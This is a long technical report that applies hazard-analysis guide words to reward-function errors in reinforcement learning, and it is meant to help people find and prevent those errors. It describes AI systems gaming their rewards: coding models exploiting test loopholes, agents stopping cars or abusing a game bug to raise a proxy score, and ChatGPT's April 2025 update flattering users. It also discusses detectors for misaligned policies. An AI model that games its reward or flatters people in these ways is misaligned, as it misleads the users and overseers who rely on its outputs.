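The explanation starts with the training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and the algorithm converts each answer's reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every answer gets a reward of 0, the answers don't differ in reward, so training changes nothing. If coin tosses set the rewards, some answers get a positive advantage and others a negative one, whether or not they are right. One would expect these random changes to cancel out over many problems.

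The formula also affects the guide words "more" and "less". Multiplying all the rewards by ten multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by ten, so the advantages stay the same. Changing the weight of a model's only reward therefore has no effect under GRPO, but in the 2019 formula it would change the balance between tone and drift.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, a rule that limits how far a token's probability can move in one round of training, usually to 20% in either direction. Once the probability has moved past that limit, the algorithm discards further updates in the same direction but still applies updates that would move it back.

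A token with a probability of 85% can fall below its lower limit of 68%, but it can't exceed its upper limit, because that would be 102%. The clipping rule can therefore only push its probability up on average. A token at 50% can cross either limit, so clipping doesn't favor it in this way. Random rewards would then strengthen whatever the model already does most of the time.

The Qwen model often writes Python code in its answers and makes up the output, since it cannot run the code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If the two accuracy rates had stayed the same, that shift would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 percentage points, roughly half the observed gain. Shao and colleagues describe the coding habit as a case study,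 not a complete explanation.

The researchers also tested the coding habit directly. Making the Qwen model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, but the same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. When the researchers rewarded a boxed answer only if the response contained no Python, the format reward stopped helping the Qwen model. The incorrect-answer reward still helped on MATH-500 under this restriction, so the coding habit cannot explain all of the gains.

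### The dispute over the cause

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the Qwen model's training data included the MATH-500 test problems. When they gave the model the first 60% of each problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newly released set of problems, the Qwen model's rate fell to 0%.

The researchers then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in any training data. Correct rewards led to steady improvement, while random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain. A fully reversed reward, which gave 1 for wrong answers and 0 for right ones, quickly ruined the model's performance. On these problems, reversing the reward had the consequence that most HAZOP teams would record for "reverse". Shao's incorrect-answer reward was a milder fault because it rewarded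 only answers that matched one particular plausible mistake.

This test changed more than the model's familiarity with the problems. The new problems were long calculations with decimal answers, and the correct reward gave partial credit for near misses. The result is therefore consistent with memorisation but does not isolate it as the cause. As Wu and colleagues point out, the memorisation and clipping explanations can also both be true, since a memorised answer consists of high-probability tokens, which clipping favours.

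Part of the gain may come from the test conditions. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen model did much better without its official chat template, the standard text placed around each question. Much of the apparent improvement only raised its score to what it could already reach without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results and raised a similar concern.

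Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the role of clipping. Using settings based on Shao's, they found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens and calculated that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction. In their runs, the Qwen model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Shao and colleagues had seen no reliable gain without clipping, although they too found that such runs varied widely.

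Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit from random rewards and weak ones do not. A Llama model trained on the output of a stronger model improved about as much as the Qwen model did, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. The smaller model's failure suggests that memorisation isn't enough for a gain. But the test was again MATH-500, and the researchers acknowledge signs of contamination in both the Llama model's base model and its teacher, so memorisation may still be necessary.

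Their mathematical argument is weaker than the experiments. They calculate how much of the useful signal random rewards destroy. For a group of $G$ answers with $n$ correct, the expected loss is

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if either 14 or 2 are, so it does not consistently favour strong models. The same expression gives the total signal that correct rewards would have provided, so the expected loss is always 100% of that signal. A strong model loses less because correct rewards would have given it less signal, which does not explain why its score rises.

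It was still unclear in 2026 why random rewards can produce large gains. In a February revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attributed the gains mainly to clipping and wrote that they need not reflect "genuine capability improvements". *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesises that such training makes a model retrieve memorised answers instead of reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty answer-checking, lists clipping, contamination and model strength as competing explanations and notes that the experiments used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

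### When to test a consequence by training

For the 2019 error, comparing the returns of candidate behaviours identifies explicit text as the best policy, provided the team knows both signs and has explicit text on its list. The method fails for random rewards because every policy has an expected reward of 0.5 under a fair coin toss and 0 under a constant 0, so all policies tie. The difference between a gain of 21.4 points and no change comes from the algorithm and the starting model, neither of which appears in the reward formula.

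If there is a tie, it is therefore safer to write "depends on the algorithm and starting model" in the consequence column than "no effect", and the team should assign someone to train on the deviation. Training should start from the model the team intends to use, since a smaller or different one may respond differently. The team should also repeat the run, because results without clipping varied by chance, and use test problems newer than the model's training data.

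A run with random rewards is also a useful control for a reward that seems to work. The conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such controls, along with tests on several families of models. If Shao's team had tested only a reward for correct answers, they could have credited it with the whole 29.1-point gain. The random run shows that as little as 7.7 points of that gain may have depended on rewarding correct answers.

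### Checks before a run

Most sign errors don't require a full training run to detect. The following checks are suggestions based on these cases, and each takes minutes.

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Score known good and bad outputs with the code that training will use | A reversed score, a weight of 0, a wrong answer key | A reversed drift penalty |
| Give the drift penalty made-up probabilities | A reversed or missing penalty | Errors in later code |
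| Train for one step on a good and a bad output, and see which becomes more likely | A sign error anywhere between the reward and the model | Effects that build up slowly |
| Score the same output twice | A random reward | A consistent but wrong reward |

The second check is necessary because the trained and original models are identical at the start. The ratio $\pi/\rho$ is then 1 for every text and its logarithm is 0, so a reversed penalty looks the same as a correct one. To test the sign, an engineer can enter a probability of 0.2 for the model in training and 0.1 for the original. With $\beta = 0.4$, the reward should fall by about 0.28, and if it rises instead, the sign is wrong.

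The third check matters because many training programs minimize a loss, so the code has to flip the reward's sign at some point. If that step is wrong, every score still looks correct, but the model learns the opposite of what was intended.

The examples should be clear-cut. Ziegler and colleagues found that two of their own team members agreed on the best of four continuations only about 60% of the time, so a reward model may reasonably rank two similar texts in either order, but it should not rank a cheerful paragraph below an explicit one. For a reward of 0 or 1, ten right and ten wrong answers are plenty, because scoring by coin flip would get all 20 correct only about once in a million tries.

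The 2019 bug came from a routine reorganisation of the code, so a single check at the start of the project would have missed it. The training program should run these checks automatically before each run and stop if one fails. During a long run, it should also send samples to someone who is awake and can stop the run.

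## Rewards altered on purpose: what happens when an agent is trained on the deviation

OpenAI's sign error was an accident, but researchers have also altered rewards deliberately, retrained the agent and measured the result. Some write plausible but wrong rewards to see how agents respond. Others use mutation testing, which automatically inserts faults into a program to check whether its tests catch them. Neither group works from guide words, but most of their alterations match one, so their measurements could go in the consequence column of a HAZOP worksheet.

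### Nine wrong rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulated tasks. In the traffic task, the agent controls a few cars among simulated human drivers. In the COVID-19 task, it tightens or relaxes social-distancing rules for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the other two, it flies a plane in the Atari game River Raid and doses insulin for a patient with type 1 diabetes. The researchers trained agents on each proxy, then scored them on a true reward they had never received.

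They sorted the proxies into three types. A misweighting error ("more" or "less") includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative importance. An ontological error ("other than") uses a different quantity to capture the same concept. A scope error ("part of") measures a quantity over only part of the time or space that matters. The guide words in the table are this report's own analysis.

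| Task | Proxy | Type | Closest guide word | Did the true reward fall? | Sharp transition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | Less | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Less | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces journey time | Ontological | Other than | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Monitors speed only near the merge | Scope | Part of | Yes | Yes |
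| COVID-19 | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | Less | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Ignores political cost | Ontological | None | Yes | Yes |
| River Raid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | Less | No | No |
| River Raid | Includes a penalty for shooting | Ontological | As well as | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Ontological | Other than | Yes | No |

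Five of the nine proxies led to misalignment, meaning a policy with a low true reward. These were one of the four misweighting errors, three of the four ontological errors and the only scope error. Nine proxies are too few to rank the guide words by danger, especially since the researchers chose how large to make each error. A weight that is slightly too low may be harmless even if a much lower one is harmful.

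Two of the ontological errors do not fit the guide word matched to their type. Ignoring political cost removes a term rather than replacing one quantity with another, which is "none" applied to that term's weight. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which uses the same task, the true reward gives political cost a weight of 10, as much as infections, and the proxy leaves it out. A team that reviewed only the proxy formula would have no node for political cost, just as the delivery vehicle's reward had no node for energy. A table of requirements would be more likely to reveal the omission.

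The table describes the shooting penalty as an addition, which fits "as well as". In the experiment, however, the researchers rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting and used the game score as the true reward, so the change is closer to "other than". Larger agents shot less but survived longer, and they scored well by passing checkpoints. Some agents exploited a bug that stops the plane at the start of a level, where it can survive indefinitely without firing. The table lists the proxy as harmless because the true reward did not fall as agents grew, but a team should still record the bug.

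The guide word fits the insulin task but doesn't show which quantity is the true reward. Pan and colleagues took the viewpoint of a patient with little money, so they made cost the true reward and health risk the proxy. Larger agents reduced the risk but used so much more insulin that treatment became more expensive. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same simulator but makes health risk the true reward and cost the proxy. Either choice is reasonable, so a team can tell which quantity is the deviation only if it has written down the design intent.

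### Faster traffic and longer journeys

In one traffic simulation, cars join a highway from a ramp. When Pan and colleagues replaced journey time with average speed in the reward, agents with small neural networks let their cars merge, which slightly slowed the others, but agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because most vehicles were already on the highway and no longer had to slow down, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

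As an invented example, suppose 18 cars are on the highway and the agent controls two more on the ramp. If the two merge, all 20 cars travel at 20 metres per second and cover a one-kilometre stretch in 50 seconds. If the two stop, the others travel at 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds. The average speed then rises from 20 to 18 × 25 / 20 = 22.5 metres per second. If the simulation ends after 300 seconds with the two cars still waiting, the average journey time also rises, from 50 to (18 × 40 + 2 × 300) / 20 = 66 seconds.

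The number of cars the agent can profitably stop is limited, because each stopped car counts as a speed of 0. With $k$ of the 20 cars stopped, the average speed is

$$\frac{25\,(20-k)}{20}$$

This is above 20 only if $k$ is less than 4. Now suppose the city monitors speed only on the highway beside the merge. Cars waiting on the ramp no longer count toward the average, which stays at 25 however many are waiting. The agent then has a reason to close the ramp completely. It could also slow traffic further upstream, so that the few cars reaching the monitored stretch can drive through it quickly.

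A worksheet row for this deviation might read as follows.

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of: speed counts only near the merge | Monitoring every road costs too much | Congestion moves to the ramp or upstream, where it has no effect on the reward | None in the formula | Measure journey times for all cars, including those that have not arrived |

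The last few words of the action matter because, if the engineers average only completed journeys, the check also leaves out the two stuck cars, and the average appears to improve from 50 seconds to 40.

The row is a prediction. Pan and colleagues found that the merge-only proxy lowered the true reward, with a sharp transition, but they describe the stopped cars only for the proxy that averages speed over all vehicles. The true objective in both cases was based on journey time, so the merge-only proxy seems to combine two deviations, "other than" (speed for journey time) and "part of" (only near the merge). The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the harm came from the restricted monitoring alone.

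### Why a harmless deviation may not stay harmless

Pan and colleagues varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. In four of the five misaligned cases, the true reward fell sharply at a certain size as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. In the COVID-19 task, for example, larger agents imposed restrictions much earlier. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but people would have faced strict rules before they saw signs of an outbreak, which could be politically damaging.

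A simple model explains the switch. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies an agent can find and carry out, and assume that training selects the one with the highest proxy return $\tilde{G}$:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \tilde{G}(\pi)$$

A more capable agent can choose from a larger set of policies. Its highest proxy return is therefore at least as high as before, but the true return of the policy it selects may rise or fall.

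For example, if the small delivery robot could only drive forwards, it would take the detour. Once engineers fit a motor that lets it reverse, it switches to the doorway and its true return falls from 11 to 6, although nobody has changed the reward. The drop is sudden because the robot has no intermediate route to take. The insulin task had no sharp transition, perhaps because an agent can raise a dose a little at a time.

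The precision of an agent's control and the length of its training matter as well as network size. In the traffic task, agents that could control their acceleration more precisely had about the same proxy reward as others but a lower true reward. In River Raid, the proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight appears harmless in the table, which compares networks of different sizes. With longer training, however, the true reward rose and then fell, so a team that tested this deviation with a short run would have recorded the wrong consequence.

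A team also cannot rely on a correlation between the proxy and the true reward. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation in most cases, including some where the true reward fell. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) likewise found that the proxies in the traffic, COVID-19 and insulin tasks correlated with the true reward under an ordinary policy. A correlation describes only the situations that one policy encounters, and training on the proxy produces a different policy, which may favor situations where the proxy and the true reward diverge.

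### An attempt to detect misaligned policies

The true reward is often unavailable once a system is in use, so Pan and colleagues tried to identify misaligned policies from their actions. A detector ran an unknown policy, compared its action probabilities with those of a trusted, human-checked policy in the same situations, and flagged large differences as suspicious. They tested this approach on 74 policies, 38 of which one of the researchers had labelled problematic.

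The score is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing scores 50%. One detector, which averaged the differences over a run, scored 89% for traffic at a bottleneck but 45% for the COVID-19 task. Another, which used the range of the differences, scored 88% for COVID-19 but 57% for the merge-only proxy. All three detectors scored below 60% on at least one task.

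A team would not know beforehand which detector suits its system. The method also measures how unusual a policy is, so a policy better than the trusted one will look unusual too. Before listing such a detector as a safeguard, the team should check that it responds to the deviation in question.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The agents of 2022 were small networks that learned each task from scratch. Many newer experiments train language models to write code and reward them for passing tests. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on incomplete tests with three known loopholes. Its pass rate on these tests rose to 86%, but its pass rate on a complete set peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%. Sustained cheating began only around step 164, so a team that stopped at step 100 would have judged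 the loopholes harmless.

Beigi and colleagues took a model that had learned to cheat and trained it on the complete tests for 80 steps, during which its cheating rate fell from 40% to 3%. When they brought back the flawed tests, sustained cheating returned within 22 steps. If a team repairs a reward but keeps the trained model, the same fault may do harm much sooner if it recurs.

In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight models learned to exploit a flawed reward without first being fine-tuned on data that included some cheating. Other models learned to exploit it within 100 steps after the researchers fine-tuned them on such data, though some of the smaller ones did so less than 20% of the time. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that a model's cheating rate before training does not determine how soon cheating becomes dominant. Changing the order of the problems, the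 number of attempts at each or the learning rate altered the timing considerably, even with the same starting model.

Other results point the opposite way. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests and found a smaller gap for stronger models. This may be partly because weak models can pass the visible tests one by one but cannot build a program that works as a whole. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models that handle images and text also hacked their rewards less, but the lowest rate was still 11.9%, for a 32-billion-parameter model with an improved reward.

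The evidence is mixed on the claim by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that more capable models and stronger optimisation make flaws in a proxy worse. Greater ability gives a model more ways to cheat, but it also makes honest work easier. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tested the second effect with what amounts to a "less" deviation, limiting how many correct answers could contribute to each training update. As the limit fell from 50 to 10, cheating took over sooner in both models tested. On easier problems without a limit, one of the two models never went back to cheating.

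Both effects depend on the model and the training run. The team should therefore record in each row the model, training length and inputs that the consequence assumes, and review the row when any of them changes. Modifying the plant prompts the same kind of review in an ordinary HAZOP.

### Mutation testing

Software engineers use mutation testing to evaluate their tests. A tool makes many copies of a program, inserts one small fault into each, and runs the tests. If a faulty copy, called a mutant, passes every test, the tests have a gap. In reinforcement learning, the tool inserts the fault before training, so someone has to train an agent before the effect can be seen. The comparison between agents trained with and without the fault has to be statistical, because even two agents trained without it can differ by chance.

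Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023), in *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*, built a tool with 11 such faults. They tested it on two simple tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, with three training algorithms, and trained 20 agents for each fault in each of the six settings. The next table lists the faults that involve rewards or the end of an episode. The guide words are again this report's own analysis.

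| Inserted fault | Change | Closest guide word | Found by comparing rewards | Found by comparing distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward noise | Adds a random number to the reward | As well as | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Repeat | Returns the previous step's reward and observation | Late | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Mangled | Returns a random reward and an unrelated random observation | None | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
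| Random | Returns the reward and observation of some other step | None | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| No discount factor | Counts future rewards in full | More | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| No reverse | Puts the rewards in the wrong order when calculating the return | Before/after | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Missing terminal state | Fails to record the end of the episode | None | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The fourth column comes from a statistical test of whether the faulty agents' rewards differed from those of 20 sound agents. The fifth comes from checking whether the faulty agents differed from the sound ones more than the sound ones differed from each other. This second method is more sensitive because it makes better use of the few agents that turned out very badly.

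Reward noise that averages 0 adds nothing to any policy's expected return, so the best policy stays the same. The agents may well have learned that policy, so the low score for reward noise does not necessarily mean that the tests were poor. The high scores for "Mangled" and "Random" don't show what a random reward would do alone, because both faults also scramble the agent's observations. These agents also started with no skills, unlike the mathematics model that improved with random rewards.

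Detection also depended on the test conditions. In the standard pole-balancing task, the test missed reward noise with one of the algorithms. When the researchers varied the weights of the cart and the pole, the same test detected the fault in three of four versions of the task. To find reward faults, a team should therefore test the trained agent in conditions it did not encounter during training.

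Tambon and colleagues also combined faults in pairs. Some pairs were harder to find than their parts, meaning that fewer test versions revealed the pair than revealed at least one of the two faults. This was true of 6 of the 12 pairs with the test based on rewards, and 16 of the 23 with the test based on distances. A HAZOP normally considers one deviation at a time, so it would not cover such pairs.

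### Faults in real reward code

The value of these experiments depends on whether programmers make such mistakes. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (2021) identified 11 types of fault in real programs and checked the list by surveying 19 people. Tambon and colleagues took some of their faults from this list and others from earlier tools. They inserted the environment faults, such as noise, at every step, and acknowledge that this may be unrealistic for a failing sensor.

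In *muPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) examined 2,787 forum posts and code-repository records and identified 48 types of fault. The eight that concern rewards appear below, with two types of scaling fault combined in one row. The researchers derived 15 operators (rules for inserting a fault) from the full list and implemented eight.

| Fault found in real projects | Closest guide word | Operator |
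|---|---|---|
| Poor reward function, for example with badly chosen weights | More, less | None |
| Reward arrives only rarely, for example at the end of the episode | Late | Proposed, not implemented |
| Reward does not cover everything the agent might do | Part of | None |
| Shaping potential is not 0 at the end of an episode | As well as | None |
| Reward needs scaling and has none, or has scaling it does not need | More, less | Proposed, not implemented |
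| Program adjusts the reward after normalising the observations | Before/after | None |
| Discount factor is too high or too low | More, less | Implemented |

The fourth row shows that programmers do make the error that Grześ described in theory. "Reverse" is missing from the table, even though OpenAI's sign error was an example of it, possibly because the researchers kept only forum questions with an accepted answer, and someone who finds a reversed sign can correct it without asking anyone.

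The tool includes only one of the three proposed reward operators, because the researchers left out those that would need special code for each task. None of the three changes the weight of a single term. General-purpose training software normally receives the reward as a single number, so a tool that works at that level can add noise or change the scale but cannot alter the collision term by itself. A team that wants to train on most of the cells in a guide-word table would have to write its own operators, though changing a weight takes only one line of code.

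For the discount factor, the share of faulty agents detected depended heavily on the tests. Thomas and colleagues made a weak set of tests from starting positions that the original agent handled easily, and a strong set from positions where a neural network predicted failure. For one spacecraft-landing algorithm, the weak tests detected 10% of the faulty agents and the strong tests detected 67%. For a car-parking task, the figures were 10% and 60%.

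### Measured consequences and their cost

Mutation testing can improve the consequence and safeguard columns of a HAZOP worksheet. Training an agent on a deviation lets developers measure the consequence, and running the project's usual tests on that agent shows whether the safeguard works. For instance, the delivery vehicle's developers could set the collision penalty to 0, retrain, and see whether the fault shows up in their 1,000 test trials. If the faulty vehicle passes, those trials are not a safeguard against a missing penalty.

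The method can also miss gaps in the original reward, because it compares a faulty agent with one trained on that reward. If a robot has no rear sensor, for example, both agents can exploit the gap and the comparison shows no difference. Pan and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring their agents on a separate true reward, and a team looking for gaps needs an equivalent, such as people who watch the agent. Thomas and colleagues also discard any pair in which the faulty agent outperforms the sound one, so their procedure would have excluded gains like those from random rewards in mathematics.

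The main disadvantage is the amount of training required. Each deviation needs at least one training run, and one is seldom enough. With one algorithm, the scores of Tambon and colleagues' 20 sound pole-balancing agents averaged 414, with a standard deviation of 143, so a single faulty agent with a score of 300 would prove little. Their tests of single faults required 1,360 faulty agents and 120 sound ones, and pairs of faults required more. Thomas and colleagues trained about 1,700 faulty agents.

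Ten runs for each of the 84 prompts in a three-term reward are practical for pole-balancing but not for larger models. Deng and colleagues used about 9,000 GPU-hours for 325 runs, or about 28 GPU-hours per run, with models of only 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. At that rate, the 840 runs would take over 23,000 GPU-hours.

A team can reduce the number of training runs by first comparing returns on paper. It can then train agents only on the deviations where the returns tie, where the agent has too many options to list, or where a wrong prediction could hurt someone. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (2026) applies a similar principle to other kinds of neural network, keeping only faults that are both realistic and hard to detect.

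Smaller models may also help. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten training runs of their smaller model and used it to predict when cheating would become dominant in the larger one. Across eight training set-ups, its predictions of the median time to that point were off by 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of each set-up. The simulator can only track behaviour that a detector already labels as cheating, so it would not reveal a loophole that nobody has recognised.

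## Added reward signals: the 2025 ChatGPT sycophancy update and similar cases

Chatbot developers often add signals to a reward that already works, and some of these additions have accidentally produced better examples of "as well as" than Pan and colleagues' nine wrong rewards, none of which was a clean example. In April 2025, OpenAI added users' ratings to ChatGPT's reward and made other changes, after which the model began to flatter people. A later OpenAI reward for a playful style turned out to favour metaphors about goblins. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, programs that scored a model's answers also received the reasoning behind them, which the developers had meant to keep out of the reward.

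### The April 2025 update

A sycophantic language model tells users what pleases them rather than what is true or useful. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, especially through flattery and agreement.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt (instructions the model receives with every conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

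OpenAI trains these models partly by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals for such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

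OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier the same week, differs slightly. It mentions thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as part of how the company normally teaches its models, and attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The accounts could both be right if the ratings had previously influenced training in some other way and became a separate reward signal only in this update. A HAZOP team would need to know whether the update added a new reward term, which falls under the guide word "as well as", or increased the weight on an existing one, which falls under "more".

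### How an added term weakens the others

A new term shifts the balance between the weights, as raising the delivery robot's energy weight did. Suppose the primary signal $p$ has a weight of 1 and the users' rating $u$ has a weight of $w$:

$$R = p + w\,u$$

If both signals use the same scale, adding a second signal with weight $w$ reduces the primary signal's share of the total weight from 100% to $1/(1+w)$, or 67% when $w$ is 0.5. The addition therefore belongs in two rows of the worksheet, under "as well as" for the whole reward and under "less" for the primary signal's relative weight. The second row is easy to overlook because an engineer who checks the primary signal will find that its weight is still 1 and its code works as before.

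Some algorithms also reduce the primary signal's effect in absolute terms. GRPO, which the random-reward experiments used, divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group. If the two signals vary equally and independently, adding the second with weight $w$ multiplies the standard deviation by $\sqrt{1+w^2}$. A one-point difference in the primary signal then has 89% of its former effect when $w$ is 0.5, and 71% when $w$ is 1. OpenAI did not name the algorithm it used, so this reduction may not apply to the ChatGPT update.

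An invented example shows how two changes can be harmful only when combined. A user asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. The primary signal scores a candid answer 7 and a flattering one 5, while users would rate them 5 and 8. Now suppose memory lets the model tailor its flattery to the user, which raises the users' rating of the flattering answer to 10. The table uses $w = 0.5$.

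| Change | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 5 | Candid |
| Memory only | 7 | 5 | Candid |
| User ratings only | 7 + 2.5 = 9.5 | 5 + 4 = 9 | Candid |
| Both | 7 + 2.5 = 9.5 | 5 + 5 = 10 | Flattering |

A team that tested each change separately would approve both. It is unknown whether anything like this happened in April 2025. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company did not publish its reward formula, and the ratings may have entered through a learned reward model, which has no separate terms to examine.

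### The guide words on the new term and the old one

The rows below are original analysis. They cover the users' rating as a new node and revisit the primary signal because the rating was added.

| Node and parameter | Deviation | Possible consequence | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| User rating: input | As well as: the thumb also records pleasure at being agreed with | The model learns to agree | Compare ratings when the user is right and when the user is wrong |
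| User rating: input | Part of: only people who press a button count | The model learns the tastes of people who rate answers | Ask a random sample of users |
| User rating: function | Reverse: a correct but unwelcome answer gets a thumbs-down | The model avoids bad news | Have experts review answers with low ratings |
| User rating: condition | Early: people rate advice before they have tried it | Pleasant advice earns a reward even if it works badly | Ask the same people again later |
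| User rating: weight | More: the rating outweighs the primary signal | The candid answer loses | Find the weight at which the order changes |
| Primary signal: weight | Less: its share falls when another term arrives | Habits that it restrained come back | Score old pairs of answers with the new reward |

OpenAI's two accounts support three of these rows. In the longer one, OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and that the primary signal lost influence. The shorter one supports the "early" row, and OpenAI planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight in response.

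The check in the last row doesn't require training a model. An engineer takes pairs of answers to the same question, scores them with the old and new rewards, and reads the pairs whose order has changed. In the business-plan example, the flattering answer would move from second to first with both changes in place. The pairs should include some flattering answers written for the check, since the current model may produce too few of them.

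### Why the tests did not stop the release

The update generally did well when OpenAI tested it on fixed datasets, but none of the tests used for release decisions measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

The company also ran a small A/B test, and the users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The metrics for these tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers, and patterns of use. The test therefore partly measured the same quantity that training had just rewarded. If flattery earns a thumbs-up, it raises both the training reward and the test score. In a HAZOP worksheet, the test should not count as a safeguard against a fault in user ratings.

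The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and several were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI weighed this unease against good test results and approval from users, released the update, and later called that the wrong decision. It has since promised to include sycophancy tests in its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when trial results are good.

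Before the release, reviewers would have seen "users reward agreement" as one of many plausible rows about several reward signals, without knowing it was the one that mattered. A guide-word review would probably still have produced the row, since OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The natural action would have been a sycophancy test, which the release process lacked. The review could not have predicted how strong the effect would be, and a worksheet row would not necessarily have delayed the update, since it went ahead despite the testers' doubts.

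### A reward for nerdiness

"Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, had a system prompt that called for playful language and enthusiasm for knowledge. OpenAI trained it with a reward for that style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that this reward also unintentionally gave high scores to metaphors about goblins and other creatures.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the model mention goblins and gremlins a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the search. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time, and it took months to find their cause.

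Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time staff looked at where they appeared. Nerdy responses made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's responses.

Staff then used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets, whereas a reward unaffected by these words would do so in about half. Comparing outputs from the same task mattered because a question about fantasy games could lead to both more mentions of goblins and a higher score for unrelated reasons.

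In the notation used earlier for "as well as", the reward computed $f(x) + h(z)$, where $x$ is playful style and $z$ is the presence of creatures. A reviewer who applied the guide word beforehand might have written "also rewards verbal tics", but surely not "also rewards goblins". The vaguer row could still have led someone to run a program during training that lists the words whose frequency has risen most, so that nobody has to guess them in advance.

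### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins also rose without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. If the rate tripled from 100 to 300 mentions per 10,000 Nerdy responses, and from 1 to 3 per 10,000 other responses, most mentions would still appear in Nerdy responses. The problem would then look confined to one personality, even though the rate had also tripled elsewhere.

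The condition $g$ in a reward term controls when the model earns the reward, but not where the model uses what it has learned, because the same network writes every response. A habit can spread even when the condition works as intended, so applying the guide words to the condition would probably not have revealed this problem. For every term with a condition, a team can also ask what would happen if the rewarded behaviour appeared when the condition is false. For instance, a delivery robot penalised for speed only in hospital corridors may also slow down on an empty street.

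A rewarded habit can also enter the next model's training data and become stronger in that model. Developers often train a new model to imitate selected outputs of earlier ones, a step called supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the data for this step in GPT-5.5's training, along with an unusual number of mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

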